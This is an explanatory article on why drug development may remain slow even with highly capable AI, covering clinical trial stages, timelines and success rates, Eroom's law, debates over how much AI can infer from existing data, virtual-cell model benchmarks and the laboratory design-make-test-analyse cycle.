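# Why drug development may stay slow even with very capable AI: laboratory experiments, animal tests and clinical trials

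## How does a new drug reach patients, and where does it fail?

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the disease, test it in cells and animals, and then test it in people in a series of trials, each usually larger than the last. A government regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. The process commonly takes more than ten years, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

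Artificial intelligence has already sped up the search for new drug molecules. Whether it can also get medicines to patients sooner depends on how long the later steps take and why so many drugs fail in them.

### The stages

A drug for osteoporosis, the thinning of bone with age, could begin with geneticists noticing that people born without a working copy of a certain protein have very dense bones that rarely break. A drug that blocks the protein might strengthen other people's bones too. The protein is then the drug's target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on.

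Chemists screen or design thousands of molecules, keep those that bind to the target, and alter them until they have one, called the candidate, that binds tightly, lasts long enough in the bloodstream and leaves most other proteins alone. Some drugs don't start from a target. Dattani and Trefethen, who present the podcast *Hard Drugs*, give the example of the malaria drug artemisinin. Tu Youyou searched more than 2,000 traditional Chinese recipes, tested dozens of them, and isolated the compound from sweet wormwood without needing to know how it worked.

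The next step is preclinical testing, the laboratory and animal studies that come before human trials. Researchers test whether the candidate strengthens bone in animals, how the body absorbs and clears it, and at what dose it begins to do harm. They use the harmful dose to work out a safe starting dose for humans. In the United States, the company then sends these results to the FDA with a plan for the first trial, which may begin if the agency does not object within 30 days and an ethics committee approves.

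In Phase 1, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take a very small dose, and later groups take larger ones, so that researchers can learn how much a person can tolerate. In Phase 2, perhaps two hundred patients with osteoporosis take one of several doses for a year while doctors measure their bone density. This is normally the first evidence of whether the drug works in people with the disease, and it helps the company choose a dose. In Phase 3, several thousand patients take the chosen dose for about three years, and doctors count broken bones.

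Doctors measure different things in the Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials here. A fracture is a clinical endpoint, meaning an outcome that patients feel or that decides survival. Bone density is a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for the fracture because doctors can measure it sooner. A surrogate can improve without the patients doing better. In 2026 Biogen reported that its Alzheimer's drug diranersen had lowered markers of tau, a protein linked to the disease, but had missed the main goal of its Phase 2 trial, a score for memory and daily function. According to Xtalks, in *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* (2026), the company also saw signs of slower decline and is continuing to develop the drug.

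Trials of benefit also need a control group, made up of patients who receive an inert pill (a placebo) or the existing treatment. Gossamer Bio's Phase 3 trial of seralutinib, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, shows why. After 24 weeks, patients on the drug could walk a median of 28.2 metres further in six minutes than at the start, but patients on placebo had gained 13.5 metres. The difference between the groups did not meet the trial's statistical threshold. Without a control group, the company might have credited the drug with the full 28.2 metres.

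The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might give it to sicker patients, or to fitter ones. Researchers therefore assign patients to the groups by chance, which is called randomisation. In a large trial, this balances age, severity of illness, diet and even factors that nobody thought to measure.

If Phase 3 succeeds, the company submits its data to the regulator, whose staff check the analysis and weigh benefit against harm. After approval, the drug goes on sale. Monitoring continues because some side effects are too rare to appear until very many people take the drug.

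### How long it takes

The newsletter Deep Phenotype, in *Sources & Evidence*, compares two standard sets of figures for development time. In Paul and colleagues' 2010 model, preclinical testing takes 12 months, Phase 1 takes 18, Phases 2 and 3 take 30 each, and submission to launch takes 18, for a total of nine years, eight of them after the first human dose. DiMasi and colleagues measured real programmes in 2016 and found nearly the same time after the first human dose, with an average of 80.8 months to submission and then 16 months of review. The individual phases were longer than in the model, at about 33, 38 and 45 months, but companies often start one phase before the previous one has ended, so adding the three together overstates the time from first human dose to submission by about three years.

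More recent figures are somewhat higher. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and sells data to drug makers. The median varies a lot from year to year. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) puts it at 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, and the rise in 2025 only returned it to its 2022 level. Part of the latest rise came from recruitment, which went from 14.9 to 16.3 months, and part came from the gaps between trials, which grew by three months according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Not all of the ten years is biologically necessary, since during those gaps no patient is under observation and the company is either deciding what to do next or not yet ready to do it.

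Much less is known about the years before the first human dose. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 14 years from first idea to launch, including 8 to 10 years of clinical development and review. That leaves roughly four to six years for finding a target, making a candidate and testing it in animals. The Knowledge Portal, an online collection of research on access to medicines, reports that there is little public data on how long preclinical work takes.

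### How many get through

The newest full set of success rates by phase comes from Citeline, a firm that tracks drug pipelines. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) analysed 10,954 programmes (each one drug for one disease) between 2014 and 2023.

| Stage | Length in Paul and colleagues' model | Share that pass, 2014–2023 | Left of 1,000 that enter Phase 1 |
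|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 18 months | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase 2 | 30 months | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 30 months | 55.0% | 73 |
| Review and launch | 18 months | 91.8% | 67 |

Multiplying the four rates gives the chance that a programme entering Phase 1 ends in approval:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7%.

In the same database, the overall success rate for 2011–2020 was 7.9%, with rates of 52.0% in Phase 1, 28.9% in Phase 2, 57.8% in Phase 3 and 90.6% at review. Phase 2 had the lowest success rate in both periods. Few drugs fail at review because companies rarely submit drugs with poor Phase 3 results.

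Other researchers get figures about twice as high. Schuhmacher and colleagues followed 2,092 drugs at 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022 and found an average success rate of 14.3%, with individual companies ranging from 8% (AbbVie) to 23% (Amgen). They counted drugs, while Chancellor counted drug-disease pairs. If a drug is tried in five diseases and approved for one, Schuhmacher's method counts one success, while Chancellor's counts one success and four failures. Estimates also depend on the data and other choices of method. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, estimated 13.8% from trials of more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. Chancellor's lower figure is probably the better guide to a particular drug's chances in a particular disease. That figure varies widely by field, from 19.1% for blood disorders to 5.3% in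 neurology, 4.7% in cancer and 4.5% for diseases of the lungs and airways.

Chancellor found that the share of drugs passing Phase 1 fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023. Much of this fall may be deliberate, because companies now often enrol patients in Phase 1, look for early signs of efficacy, and drop weak drugs before spending more on them. But earlier screening alone should have raised the pass rates for Phases 2 and 3, and those have fallen too. Chancellor's other explanations are that the easier diseases already have treatments, and that many companies work in the same areas, especially cancer, where a drug that works but is no better than its rivals has no market.

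Over a longer period, the failure rate has changed little. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gathered 60 published estimates covering 1963 to 2017. On average, 89.7% of drugs entering trials failed in the 1960s, 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s. The early samples were small, often under a hundred drugs, so the dip in the 1980s may be less reliable than it looks.

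### Why drugs fail

Drugs that fail in Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials most often do so because they do not help patients enough. Deep Phenotype cites Arrowsmith's 2011 analysis, in which lack of efficacy accounted for 51% of failures in Phase 2 and 66% in Phase 3. Safety accounted for another 21% of Phase 3 failures and commercial reasons for 7%. *Phase II and phase III failures* (Harrison, 2016) attributed about half of the failures in those two phases from 2013 to 2015 to lack of efficacy. Deep Phenotype also cites a sample of 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008, of which 54% failed. Of those failures, 57% were due to lack of efficacy, 22% to commercial or funding reasons and 17% to safety, with the rest unexplained.

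The main causes of failure are different if the count begins before human trials. *Why do so many promising compounds never become drugs?* (Magee, 2019) summarises pooled data from AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer. Toxicity in laboratory and animal tests stopped 40% of the compounds that failed, and a company's decision to leave a field of research stopped 32%. Harm to people in trials accounted for 8%, split evenly between Phases 1 and 2, and lack of efficacy for only 4%. These figures are consistent with the others because most of these compounds never reached the patients in whom their efficacy could be tested.

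Magee, who writes for a group that defends animal research, interprets the 40% as dangerous compounds kept away from people. Some of them surely were dangerous, but no human ever took them, so we don't know how many would have been harmless in people. Filipova and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it, draw nearly the opposite lesson from failures in clinical trials. They class 77% of these failures as biological (efficacy, safety, or the way the body handles the drug) and argue that animal tests should have predicted more of them.

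Business reasons may be growing in importance. Epistemic AI (2026), a company that sells AI tools to drug developers, examined 3,180 Phase 2 and 3 trials that sponsors stopped early. The rate of such stoppages doubled from 11% to 22% between 2013 and 2023, and strategic decisions overtook efficacy as the leading cause. However, stopped trials are different from failed drugs. The count omits trials that ran to the end and found no benefit, and it includes trials that stopped because too few patients enrolled, even if the company tries again. Clinical Trials Arena found that poor recruitment was the most common reason for stopping a trial between 2010 and 2021, at 25.4%. Some "strategic" decisions may also follow disappointing early data.

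"Lack of efficacy" covers several mistakes. In the osteoporosis example, the target might be wrong because blocking the protein does nothing for bones that have already aged. The target might be right, but too little of the drug reaches the bone at a dose people can tolerate. Or the drug might work, but the trial was too small to detect it. No one has good figures for how common each of these is, but there are several reasons to think wrong targets account for a large share of the failures.

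Around 1991, about 40% of drug failures occurred because the body absorbed the drug poorly or broke it down too quickly. Companies began to screen for these faults early with quick laboratory tests, and by 2000 the share had fallen to about 10%. Failures due to lack of efficacy did not improve over the same period.

AstraZeneca's experience is similar. After the company imposed stricter checks on its targets, on whether enough drug reached the tissue, and on the choice of patients, the share of its candidates that completed Phase 3 successfully rose from 4% (2005–2010) to 19% (2012–2016). Its scientists attributed the remaining failures mainly to incorrect hypotheses about the disease. This is the company's own assessment, and it did not publish a breakdown of the failures by cause.

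Evidence from human genetics is stronger because it comes from many companies. When a natural variant links the target's gene to the disease, as with the dense-boned people above, a drug is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, and 3.7 times as likely if a single gene causes the disease. Such a variant is in effect a natural experiment in people, so the finding suggests that many other drugs fail because nobody had comparable evidence that their target mattered.

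### What it costs

Estimates of the cost of developing one new drug run from about $1 billion to more than $6 billion. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of laboratory and computer models, gives a conservative range of $1–2 billion. PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade body, uses $2.6 billion, according to In Vivo's *Bouncing Back From A Phase III Flop*, and Schuhmacher and colleagues cite $6.1 billion. The estimates differ mostly because they include different things.

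Failed drugs are the largest cost in drug development. At Chancellor's success rates, about 15 programmes must enter Phase 1, and two must enter Phase 3, for each approval. Epistemic AI estimates that Phase 3 costs $50–250 million per drug. Filipova and colleagues estimate that roughly 75% of all research spending goes on drugs that fail. If the total were $2 billion, $1.5 billion would go on failures and $500 million on the drug that patients receive.

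The cost of developing a drug also includes the cost of capital. A company that spends $100 million on early research may wait ten years before it sells anything, and its investors could have put the money elsewhere. At a return of 10% a year, the $100 million would have grown to $259 million, and many economists count the larger sum as the cost. The cost of capital makes up a little under half of DiMasi and colleagues' $2.6 billion estimate, so faster development would make drugs cheaper to develop even if each trial cost as much to run as it does now.

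The $6.1 billion figure comes from a simpler method, which divides companies' research spending by the number of new drugs they produce. It therefore includes spending on work that leads to no new drug, such as trials of an existing medicine in another disease.

### Eroom's law

The cost of developing a new drug, however it is estimated, has risen for most of the past 75 years. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The decline is striking because research tools improved so much over the same period. Chemists learned to make and screen molecules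 far faster, and the price of reading DNA fell sharply.

Scannell and colleagues offered four explanations. They called one the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new song would struggle to sell if everyone could get the whole Beatles catalogue for free, and a new drug must compete with all the good older drugs that are now cheap generics. Our imagined osteoporosis pill has to improve on inexpensive tablets that already prevent many fractures. They also blamed regulators, who have asked for more evidence of safety after each scandal and seldom relax those requirements later. And they blamed companies' habit of adding staff and money in the hope of beating rivals to market.

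Scannell and colleagues also argued that the industry had overrated what basic biology and mass screening could do, and this explanation bears most directly on AI. Companies became very good at finding molecules that bind to a chosen target, but this step did not decide whether a drug helped patients. If Scannell and colleagues are right, an even faster search for molecules will disappoint too, unless it comes with better knowledge of which targets matter.

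The law has not held steadily since. In 2020, Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that output per dollar had stopped declining around 2010 and had since recovered a little. They credited this largely to better evidence for choosing targets and patients. Launches have been high. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new active substances that reached patients somewhere in the world in 2025, and 388 over five years.

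However, companies are also making many more attempts. Deep Phenotype cites an analysis by the consultancy L.E.K. in which the number of active programmes rose from about 11,000 in 2015 to 21,000 at the end of 2024. Over a similar period, the number of new targets entering the pipeline each year fell from around 100 before the pandemic to 30, and about a quarter of all drug-target pairs involved only 37 targets. A pipeline twice as large can deliver more drugs even if each one is less likely to succeed, and Chancellor's figures suggest that this has happened. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that success rates across the industry were the same in 2025 as the year before, although small companies that use AI did better than their peers in Phase 1.

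## Can an AI work out what a drug will do without testing it?

If many drugs fail because they act on the wrong target, an AI that understood disease better than any scientist could prevent years of wasted trials. It might even predict a drug's effects well enough to make some trials unnecessary. Whether it could do this depends on how much of the missing knowledge can be found in existing measurements. Some of it may be there unnoticed, but some would require measurements that nobody has made yet.

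### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to compress decades of medical progress into a few years, but he does not expect this to happen immediately. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) explains why using the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei proposes asking, in the same way, how much greater intelligence would help with a particular task, and how soon.

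The essay imagines "powerful AI" that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run. Amodei lists five things that would still limit it:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to run one after another because each builds on the last.
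- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, ethics and habits slow things down, including the legal requirements for clinical trials.
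- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some energy.

If a small error in measuring a chaotic system's starting state grows tenfold every week, measuring that state a thousand times more precisely extends a reliable forecast by only three weeks, however clever the forecaster is. The body is not chaotic in every respect, since it holds its temperature and blood sugar fairly steady. But two patients who look identical to their doctors can respond very differently to the same drug.

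Amodei considers the first three limits the main ones in biology, with human constraints also mattering once clinical trials begin. He writes that biological data is lacking more in quality than in quantity. A laboratory can measure thousands of proteins in a tissue sample without knowing which cells they came from or what stage of growth those cells had reached, and a more intelligent AI can't recover those details if nobody recorded them.

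Amodei also expects the limits to loosen over time. AI might invent laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments, or help governments simplify the rules for trials. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of his essay but predicts that human failings and legal constraints will slow progress more than he thinks.

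### When two explanations fit the same data

The particle physicists' problem arises in medicine too. In the osteoporosis example, the people with very dense bones had lacked a certain protein since before birth. The protein might slow the building of bone throughout life, or only while the skeleton is growing. Either would explain their dense bones. But a 70-year-old who starts taking a drug that blocks the protein would get stronger bones only in the first case.

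Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty exact:

odds of A over B after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

When both accounts predict the existing data equally well, the fraction in brackets equals 1, and the odds stay the same however long someone thinks about the data. A new experiment can change the odds. Suppose a small study in older patients would show stronger bones 90% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time, by chance, if B is true. A positive result would multiply the odds by nine, turning even odds into a 90% probability that A is right.

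This argument applies only if the two accounts fit all the existing data equally well, and often nobody has checked. A published study of adults who lost the protein late in life, for example, might already favour one of them. It also matters how likely each account was before the data. Physicists have done well by treating simple theories as more likely from the start, but simplicity is a weaker guide in biology, because evolution adds new parts to old ones and rarely simplifies the result.

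### What reasoning can do with existing evidence

The history of HDL, often called "good" cholesterol, shows how useful overlooked evidence can be. Doctors had long known that people with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. This might be because HDL protects the arteries, or because people who are healthy for other reasons have more of it. In 2012 Roche stopped a trial of dalcetrapib in nearly 16,000 patients because the drug had raised HDL by about a third without preventing heart attacks. In the same year, geneticists reported that people with a gene variant that raises HDL from birth had about as many heart attacks as everyone else. If someone had made that comparison before the trial began in 2008, Roche would have had good reason to doubt the drug. An AI that read everything and looked for such natural experiments could find more of them, although it would still be relying on what had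 happened to real people.

Reasoning can also rule out bad ideas without the expense of a trial, such as a molecule that binds so weakly that a patient would have to swallow 50 grams of it a day. But it can rule out good drugs too, and a company that drops one because of a wrong prediction will probably never find out.

Choosing which experiments to run may be the most valuable thing a better reasoner could do. A laboratory trying to decide between accounts A and B would learn far more by giving the bone drug to old mice than to young ones, because both accounts predict stronger bones in an animal that is still growing. The experiment in old mice would take no longer.

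The savings grow with the number of possible explanations. Suppose there are 1,000, exactly one is right, and each experiment gives a clear yes or no. A laboratory that tests them one at a time will need about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment splits the remaining explanations in half, ten are enough, because 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. At three weeks per experiment, that is 30 weeks instead of nearly 29 years. Real experiments are noisier and seldom split the possibilities so neatly, but choosing them more intelligently could still greatly speed up research without making any cell grow faster. Some waiting would remain, because the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

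Amodei suggests that major discoveries, made about once a year, may drive more than half of all progress in biology. These are often new tools for measuring or altering living things, and Amodei thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists had known of the defence since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to recognise this use for it.

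The history of CRISPR supports Amodei only in part. In 2005, researchers compared published sequences and discovered that bacteria store fragments of viral DNA between the odd repeats in their own DNA. A good enough AI could have done that as soon as the sequences were available. But biologists then had to expose bacteria to viruses to confirm that the fragments gave protection, and do more laboratory work to learn how the system cuts DNA. Better reasoning would have removed some of the 25 years, though nobody can say how many.

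### How much data is enough?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, on Kelly's site The Technium, Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the answer is not there. Finding it will take a great many experiments, and most experiments on living things take days, months or years. Faster computers do not remove this wait, because researchers must still check a sped-up simulation of a cell against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

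Kelly argues convincingly against the prediction that an AI would solve protein folding within hours, order some proteins by email and have working nanotechnology a couple of days later. The essay is less useful for judging how much faster research could go, because Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science but does not estimate how many of today's experiments a better scientist could skip.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, gives two more specific reasons for doubt in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*. The first is a lack of data. Image generators learned from billions of pictures, and reading articles about art would not have been enough. Medicine has no comparable collection of detailed molecular measurements of human bodies, and Miller guesses that we have about 0.01% of the data needed to cure ageing. The second reason is slow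 feedback. People can judge a chatbot's answer in seconds, so developers can correct it quickly, but the effects of an anti-ageing drug, including thousands of possible side effects, might take decades to appear.

One reader of Miller's post suggested ways around both problems. The reader proposed simulating the body from its atoms up. Miller replied that biology spans too many scales, from molecular events that last femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) to diseases that take decades. A year contains about 3 × 10²² femtoseconds, and someone would still have to measure where the atoms were at the start. The reader also suggested that an AI could create its own data by running trillions of tests on tissue in tiny devices and experimenting on zebrafish that develop cancer within two to four weeks. Miller called these ideas wildly speculative.

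Miller's argument about feedback seems stronger than the argument about missing data. Experiments on tissue and fish could supply a great deal of data, but they would not show what a drug does to a person over 20 years. Medicine has never needed a complete model of the body, as the discovery of artemisinin shows. Missing data makes each guess less likely to be right, so researchers have to test more guesses.

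Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, makes a bold case for learning a lot from little data. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), people as intelligent as Einstein are a thousand times as common as in our world. One night the stars begin to flicker, one per second, and over about a month and a half they transmit 4,194,304 bits of data. The bits form a picture, and another arrives ten years later. From a few such pictures, humanity works out much of the physics of the universe they came from.

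Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in the evidence. In the story, a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what can be inferred. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But Yudkowsky thinks we are nowhere near this limit, though people tend to assume we must be close to it because it exists.

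The apple is a poor example, as a computational physicist argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Near the Earth, Einstein's and Newton's predictions for the fall differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would have general relativity in mind as one possibility, perhaps not the leading one. His claim is about how little data it takes to think of a theory, and choosing the right one may take more.

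The story itself illustrates the difference. After the first picture, the scientists have two main theories, and a planet full of geniuses can't work out which is right in ten years of thought. The second picture settles it within 128 bits, or about two minutes. After the third, they have to make a major revision to the winning theory.

Yudkowsky also relies on physics being fairly simple, but human biology is complicated. The laws of physics would allow countless living things that never evolved, so no one could deduce from those laws alone, without observation, which protein restrains the growth of human bone. Even so, Yudkowsky may well be right that people use data inefficiently. Biologists have already collected huge amounts of it, and nobody knows how many discoveries could still be made from it.

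### The 1911 test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for this kind of inference. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that researchers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

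General relativity is a good choice because Einstein had so little data to go on. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who also works at Google DeepMind, argues that this is where language models fall short. Zahavy argues that AI is good at finding patterns in many examples and at deducing consequences from known premises, but not at inventing the premises. On this view, a language model could have done much of Einstein's mathematics if given his assumptions, but it could not have come up with them.

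Several people have tried versions of the test, mostly without success. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that an independent researcher trained on texts from before 1900. When the researcher told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it usually produced plausible imitations of old physics writing.

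Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Another team's model was supposed to be trained only on text from 1930 or earlier, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, probably because some documents were wrongly dated. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall events from after its cutoff, some later text has got into its training data. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) suggest a more formal version, in which a committee chooses a past breakthrough and the AI receives a filtered collection of everything known before it.

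These early failures are weak evidence about the best AI systems. Far less text exists from before 1911 than from today, so models trained only on the older text are likely to be much less capable. A future system might well pass the test.

Passing would still not show that an AI could do without experiments. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. His finished theory of 1915 gave about 1.75, roughly twice as much, and astronomers' photographs of a 1919 eclipse favoured the later figure. A drug company that relied on a first calculation with an error that large would give patients the wrong dose.

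### Mathematics, proteins and cells

AI has advanced fastest where it has plenty of material to learn from and can quickly check its answers. Problems in medicine and related fields vary greatly in both respects.

| Problem | What an AI can learn from | How people check the answer | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Published proofs and endless practice problems | A computer verifies every step | Seconds to hours |
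| Shape of a protein | Many thousands of measured shapes | Compare with a measured shape | Seconds if someone has measured it, otherwise often months |
| A cell's response to a change in a gene | Experiments on thousands of genes, mostly in a few cell lines | Make the change and measure the cell | Days to weeks |
| A drug's benefit to patients | Past trials and health records | Run a clinical trial | Months to years |

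In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. According to ifeng's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code, and a computer has checked every line. The proof is too long for a person to read in full, but checking it doesn't require waiting for an experiment.

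AI can solve some physics problems by reasoning alone, but others need experiments. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. Its score rose to 49 out of 50 after the physicists found mistakes in some of their own answers, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). An AI can also write down consistent theories of quantum gravity, which try to unite Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, but the machines needed to test them are far beyond current technology.

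Predicting the shapes of proteins has been AI's great success in biology. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. But it depended on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured in laboratories and put in a public archive since 1971. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 each, measuring them again would cost about $17 billion.

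AlphaFold also used the DNA records of many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins gives clues about which parts lie close together. Researchers could also test AlphaFold fairly, in a regular competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its success supports Yudkowsky, because the data contained far more information than people had been able to extract, but it also supports Kelly, because thousands of scientists had spent decades collecting that data.

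Cells are much harder to predict. Biologists can raise or lower the activity of one gene and measure how all the others respond. A virtual cell, a computer model meant to predict how a cell responds to a drug or a genetic change, should be able to forecast the result. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven models on this task. Five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of cell data. The other two were the deep-learning models GEARS and CPA.

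The main test used an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted gene activity for the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits of the pairs. To measure error, they took the difference between predicted and actual activity for each of the 1,000 most active genes, squared the differences, added them and took the square root.

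They compared the models with a very simple rule that adds together the effects of the two single genes:

predicted activity for A and B together = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

If a gene's activity is normally 5 (on a logarithmic scale), and turning up A raises it to 6 while turning up B raises it to 7, the rule predicts that turning up both will raise it to 6 + 7 − 5 = 8. This rule had a substantially smaller error than all seven models.

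By design, the rule cannot predict surprises, such as two genes that do more together than their separate effects suggest. The team found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 possible ones, or about 4%. None of the models was better at finding them than a baseline that assumed the cell would not change.

Another test used only the models that could predict the effect of changing a gene whose effects they had never seen. None consistently beat simply predicting the average of the effects in the training data. The method that consistently did best was a simple linear model that had learned from similar gene changes in a different type of cell. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This makes sense, because when the activity of genes A and B rises and falls together in undisturbed cells, A might control B, B might control A, or something else might control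 both. Changing A and measuring what happens to B helps to distinguish these possibilities.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, but others have found much the same. In a Pfizer study, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found a simple method that beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well.

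The main reply is that these comparisons may measure the wrong thing. Suppose a gene's activity rises by 2 in half of the experiments and falls by 2 in the other half. A model that always predicts no change has an average squared error of 4. A model that predicts a full rise or fall, and gets the direction right 60% of the time, has an error of 6.4. The second model scores worse even though it has learned something about the direction of the change, which a drug developer would want to know. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that newer comparisons have found measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

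Simple methods have also matched deep learning on a different task, predicting a treatment's effect on one group of cells from its known effect on others. In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, a method with no neural network equalled or beat the deep-learning models on four datasets.

All of these studies tested specialised models. A general AI such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude could combine their predictions with everything in the published literature, and might do considerably better. But it would face the same shortage of measurements. The leukaemia experiment tracked 19,264 genes, which can form about 186 million pairs, and the biologists had tested 124 of those pairs, in one type of cell. If an AI chose the next pairs well, only a small fraction of the rest would need testing, though it is unknown how small. A laboratory would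 still have to grow the cells for each pair tested.

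## How far can AI and robots speed up laboratory experiments?

Chemists rarely get a drug molecule right the first time. They design a batch of molecules, make them, test them in the lab and analyse the results, which guide the next batch. Drug developers call this the design-make-test-analyse cycle, and a project may repeat it many times before it finds a drug candidate. Even an excellent AI usually needs the results of one round to plan the next, so the pace of early research depends on how many rounds a project needs and how long each one takes.

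### The cycle

Times vary a lot between laboratories, but one round of a routine project might look like this:

| Step | An ordinary pill | A small protein |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 days | 1–2 days |
| Make | 4 weeks | 1–3 weeks |
| Test | 1 week | A few days |
| Analyse | 4 days | Less than a day |

Making the molecule usually takes longest. A chemist may need half a dozen reactions in a row to build one new compound. To make a protein, a laboratory normally orders DNA that encodes it, puts the DNA into living cells and collects the protein they produce. In the 2024 essay *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty says that cloning, which means copying DNA and getting it into cells, takes up to a week because each of its several steps takes between a few hours and a day.

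For the pill, design and analysis take 7 of the round's 42 days, so an AI that did both instantly would shorten the round by only a sixth.

A project can save time by running fewer rounds of experiments, shortening each round, or testing more molecules at once. Testing more at once is the easiest if there is enough money, but it does not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

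Suppose the osteoporosis pill has five places where a chemist can attach any of 20 chemical groups, and the best group for one place depends on what sits at the others. The chemist makes 20 versions that differ at the first place, keeps the best, and builds on it to try 20 groups at the second. Five rounds of six weeks take 30 weeks. Ten times as many robots would not shorten this, because the laboratory already makes the 20 molecules in each round at the same time. To skip the waiting, it would have to make every combination at once:

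20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 3.2 million molecules

Even at $1,000 each, all 3.2 million molecules would cost $3.2 billion. If the best group at each of the five places did not depend on the groups at the others, a first round of 100 molecules would identify those groups, and a second round could combine them. The two rounds would take 12 weeks.

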